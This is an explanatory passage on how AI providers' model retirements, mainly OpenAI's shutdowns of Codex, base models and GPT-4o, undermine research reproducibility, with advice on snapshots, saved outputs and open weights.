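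The classifier behind this estimate missed many real uses, and leaving out models whose use is still rising could make recent lifespans look too short. When Trišović checked for the second problem by requiring a longer record for each model, the decline in lifespans shrank only modestly. Models with open weights did not stay in use noticeably longer than closed ones released in the same year, which suggests that researchers mostly abandon models because better ones come out. If so, few people will still be using a model when its provider retires it, and many of them will be checking or extending old work.

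*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an extreme case. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar used a commercial hosting service to measure how consistently open language models identify the structure of a prompt. By 17 August the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the paper, including four of the eight in the main results. Other researchers may be able to run copies of these models elsewhere, but they could not be sure of matching the way the service had run them. Sarkar had saved 293 of the raw outputs and could still recalculate several of the main analyses from them. Sarkar estimated that half the paper would have been impossible to check without those files.

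## What have laboratories and researchers changed since?

OpenAI now usually gives at least six months' notice before it shuts off one of its main models, although in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Longer notice lets people finish their experiments, but OpenAI still shut down its last two public base models in September 2026. Researchers who want a base model now mostly use one from another developer that publishes the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download.

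### Longer notice

In July 2023, less than four months after the Codex email, OpenAI gave customers just under six months to leave its older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. It also explained its decision more fully, saying that its chat interface now accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API and that it wanted to make better use of its computers. OpenAI offered to pay customers' costs of reprocessing their text with its newer embedding model, and promised support to those who had fine-tuned a model it was retiring. It made no similar offer to researchers who would have to redo experiments.

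No later notice for a language model has been nearly as short as the one in March 2023. These are some of the main ones on OpenAI's list of retirements:

| Notice given | Models | Time until shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 March 2023 | code-davinci-002 and three other Codex models | 3 days |
| 6 July 2023 | older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models | just under 6 months |
| 6 June 2024 | GPT-4-32K | 1 year |
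| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 3 months |
| 26 September 2025 | davinci-002 and babbage-002 | 1 year |
| 22 April 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 6 months |
| 11 June 2026 | GPT-5 and o3 | 6 months |
| 14 October 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 3 months |

OpenAI now also publicly promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it.

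OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced this policy. Its *Changelog*, which lists API changes, has no entry for the policy between mid-January and early August 2026. The policy was in the documentation by 3 August. Its wording can't be older than February 2026, because one of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released that month. So OpenAI was already giving six months' notice for most of its main models before it wrote the policy in this form.

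OpenAI then broke the policy within months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are generally available models, but OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down their remaining snapshots on 14 January 2027. Two weeks earlier, it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months' notice. Digital Matters, in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), pointed out the discrepancy and noted that OpenAI had given no reason. OpenAI has not cited safety or compliance in its documentation either. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and more than three weeks later nobody had replied.

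This matters for research because GPT-4o is widely used. Wolfrath and colleagues did not count its uses in biomedical papers as exposed to retirement, because it had no shutdown date then, but now it does. If a paper published after mid-January 2025 used one of these snapshots through the API, that snapshot will be unavailable within two years of publication.

OpenAI can also change the policy. Between August and November 2026 it added image generation models to the group that gets only three months' notice, and on 10 November it gave GPT-Image-2 exactly that. A published minimum is better for customers than none, but it is not a contract, and even six months' notice would not be enough for a researcher planning a two-year project.

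### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, without warning, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison wrote that this could be "a sudden and unpleasant loss" for people who relied on the model for advice about their lives. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, and Altman assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

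On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice after promising ample notice. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model. As with code-davinci-002, OpenAI underestimated how attached people were to an old model, reversed its decision within days, and made a promise that it kept only loosely. Researchers were largely unaffected this time because GPT-4o stayed on the API.

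### The end of OpenAI's public base models

Advance notice of a model's retirement helps someone with a half-finished experiment, but it does little for someone who wants to check the result two years later or whose research question requires a kind of model the company no longer offers.

When OpenAI announced its last base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, in July 2023, it said it had no plans to release further models through the Completions API, the older interface that takes plain text instead of a conversation. OpenAI preferred the chat format because it often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a program passes to the model. These are good reasons for a company that sells assistants, but the chat format doesn't help researchers who want to study a model before it is trained as an assistant.

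OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for davinci-002, a tenth of the price of the old davinci, but advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. In October 2024, after two months' notice, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning runs on both base models. After that, nobody outside the company could use them for new training experiments like those of Meinke and Evans. Microsoft says it retired both models from Azure on 27 January 2025, 20 months before OpenAI did.

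In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down davinci-002 and babbage-002, along with other models whose use was declining. OpenAI's *All models* page now marks both as shut down, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent list, gives the planned date as 28 September 2026. Versions that customers had fine-tuned were due to last until 23 October. OpenAI suggested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini as replacements, both of which are instruction-tuned.

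OpenAI doesn't describe any model it still offers to the public as a base model. It may give selected outsiders access to one, as it did with the GPT-4 base model, but it doesn't advertise this. OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new training runs.

### Published weights

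Publishing a model's weights is the most complete remedy for future research. Anyone with a copy can run the same model for as long as they have suitable hardware, read its probabilities for every possible next token, and train it further. If OpenAI had published the weights of code-davinci-002, it could not have ended researchers' access to the model.

Several developers have released base models far stronger than code-davinci-002. Meta published the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published base versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. All three models also have instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can now compare base and tuned models, as janus attempted in 2022, without having to guess which base model goes with which tuned one. OpenAI released two open-weights models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b,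 but published only the tuned versions, so they can't be used for this comparison.

Researchers who want to know whether a behavior came from the training data need that data as well as the model's weights, and preferably copies of the model from several points in training. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, James Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families that come with all of this. These models are much less capable than the leading ones, so a researcher may have to choose between studying a strong model and one whose training is fully known.

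Even if laboratories were more open, recent base models would still differ from the old ones, because their training data almost certainly include plenty of text that chatbots wrote. A recent base model may therefore imitate a chatbot even without instruction tuning. The training data of davinci-002 ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Pythia's data are also older than ChatGPT, but its models are weak.

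Cost is another limit. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than fits in the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Researchers can store the parameters less precisely, but this can change how the model behaves. They can also pay a hosting service, but a host can withdraw models too, as Sarkar found with ten of them. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that gives researchers free access to the internal workings of widely used open models. Europe has a similar project.

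Developers have reasons not to publish weights. They can't withdraw published weights if someone finds a dangerous use for the model, and users can train away its safeguards. A base model was never trained to refuse requests. Publishing weights also reveals a model's size and design to competitors and lets them sell access to it. Michaelov and colleagues attribute much of the industry's secrecy to this kind of competition.

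The security argument against releasing code-davinci-002 is now weak, since anyone can download a much more capable model. Secrecy may still be a reason to withhold the weights, which outsiders could use to learn more about the model's undisclosed training and to look for private or copyrighted text it had memorized. OpenAI hasn't said which of these considerations, if any, has kept it from publishing the model.

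### Continued access for researchers

A company that won't publish an old model's weights can keep the model running for people it approves, as OpenAI did with code-davinci-002 until January 2024. This arrangement protects the company's secrets and lets the company block misuse. It also lets researchers study models that nobody would publish, such as the base version of a leading system.

The main drawback for the company is the cost of keeping a large model ready for occasional requests. The original davinci would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping it loaded would have required at least five 80-gigabyte chips, even when nobody was using it. A company could save money by loading old models only for a few announced weeks a year. This schedule would be awkward for exploratory work but good enough for checking a published result.

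OpenAI now says some customers may be able to pay to reserve dedicated computers and keep using a model after its shutdown date. It has changed its definition of a shutdown accordingly, to mean only that the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI doesn't publish prices, and customers have to ask its sales team for terms. It seems unlikely that many university groups could afford this, and credits from the Researcher Access Program don't cover retired models.

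According to Michaelov and colleagues, closed models can support reliable measurements only if users can choose an exact version, keep access to it for a reasonable time, and have some assurance that it is still the same model. The researchers knew of no provider that offered all three. OpenAI's dated snapshots give users some choice of version, but outsiders can't check that a snapshot has stayed the same, and access ends when OpenAI retires it.

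### Preserving weights without access

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its concerns about retiring models included the loss to researchers, the attachment some users form to a model, and the possible welfare of the models. It said it would still retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number served.

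Storing weights is very cheap by comparison. A copy of a model the size of davinci fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company that keeps the weights can also restore access later, which is impossible once it deletes them. But until it restores access, outside researchers can do no more with a preserved model than with a deleted one. Anthropic did not promise to make its old models available again.

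After retiring Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers in its chat product and, on request, through its API. This access was broader than what OpenAI offered for code-davinci-002, which was only for researchers. But it was an exception, and Claude 3 Opus is instruction-tuned, so keeping it available doesn't give anyone a base model to compare it with.

Anthropic does not give longer notice than OpenAI. The company announced on 30 September 2026 that it would shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese table of retirement dates. This two months' notice is a third of what OpenAI promises for a comparable model.

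### What researchers can do

In April 2023, a few weeks after the Codex shutdown, the computational linguist Anna Rogers and several colleagues argued that closed models make bad baselines. A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare with their own. Reviewers had begun asking for comparisons with ChatGPT, and Rogers proposed that they not be allowed to require comparisons with any model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible.

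ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences on language processing, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other policy on closed models at a research venue. Under the rule, researchers shouldn't have to pay for a closed model or build part of a paper on one that may soon disappear. But they can still choose to use one, and if they don't, readers may not know how far a new method lags behind the best commercial system.

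Michaelov and colleagues go further and recommend open weights whenever they are available. They want researchers who use a closed model to justify the choice, and reviewers to treat a missing justification as grounds for rejection. But they think closed models are good enough for some purposes. If a model finds a mathematical proof, others can check the proof without the model. One recorded success shows that a system can do a task, even if nobody can measure how often it succeeds. Someone studying how chatbots affect the public should test the ones the public uses.

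Researchers are more skeptical of benchmark scores and comparisons between closed models. Besides the risk of retirement, they worry that a commercial product may add hidden instructions, filters or tools to the model, so outsiders can't tell which part produced a result. The worry about hidden additions is a fair objection to precise claims about one system, but it is less persuasive against a broad claim that holds across many models from different companies, since hidden features are unlikely to produce the same pattern in all of them.

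Researchers who use a closed model should record the exact snapshot and the dates on which they ran it. A general name such as gpt-4o is not enough, because the provider can point it at a different snapshot, or sometimes a different model. OpenAI planned to switch programs that called davinci to davinci-002 automatically in January 2024, and Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model from 1 December 2026, according to oaoage. Such a switch could happen during a long experiment without producing an error message. OpenAI has made planning somewhat easier by adding shutdown dates to the information that programs can request about each model.

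Even an exact snapshot name can be hard to match to a retirement date. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user went through OpenAI's April 2026 list and found that it sometimes gave a general name without the specific snapshot, and that it included a GPT-4 preview OpenAI had shut off a month earlier. The user wrote a corrected list as code so that other people's programs could check it.

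Recording which model snapshot a study used doesn't help anyone run it after it is retired, so researchers should also save and publish the raw outputs, as Sarkar's case showed. These should include repeated runs and, where the API provides them, token probabilities. If researchers also run at least part of the experiment on an open model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with StarCoder, others can repeat that part in full.

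Outputs are difficult to collect after a model is shut down. On 14 October 2026 someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs, logs or benchmark data from two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots that OpenAI had shut down two years earlier. Nobody had answered by late November.
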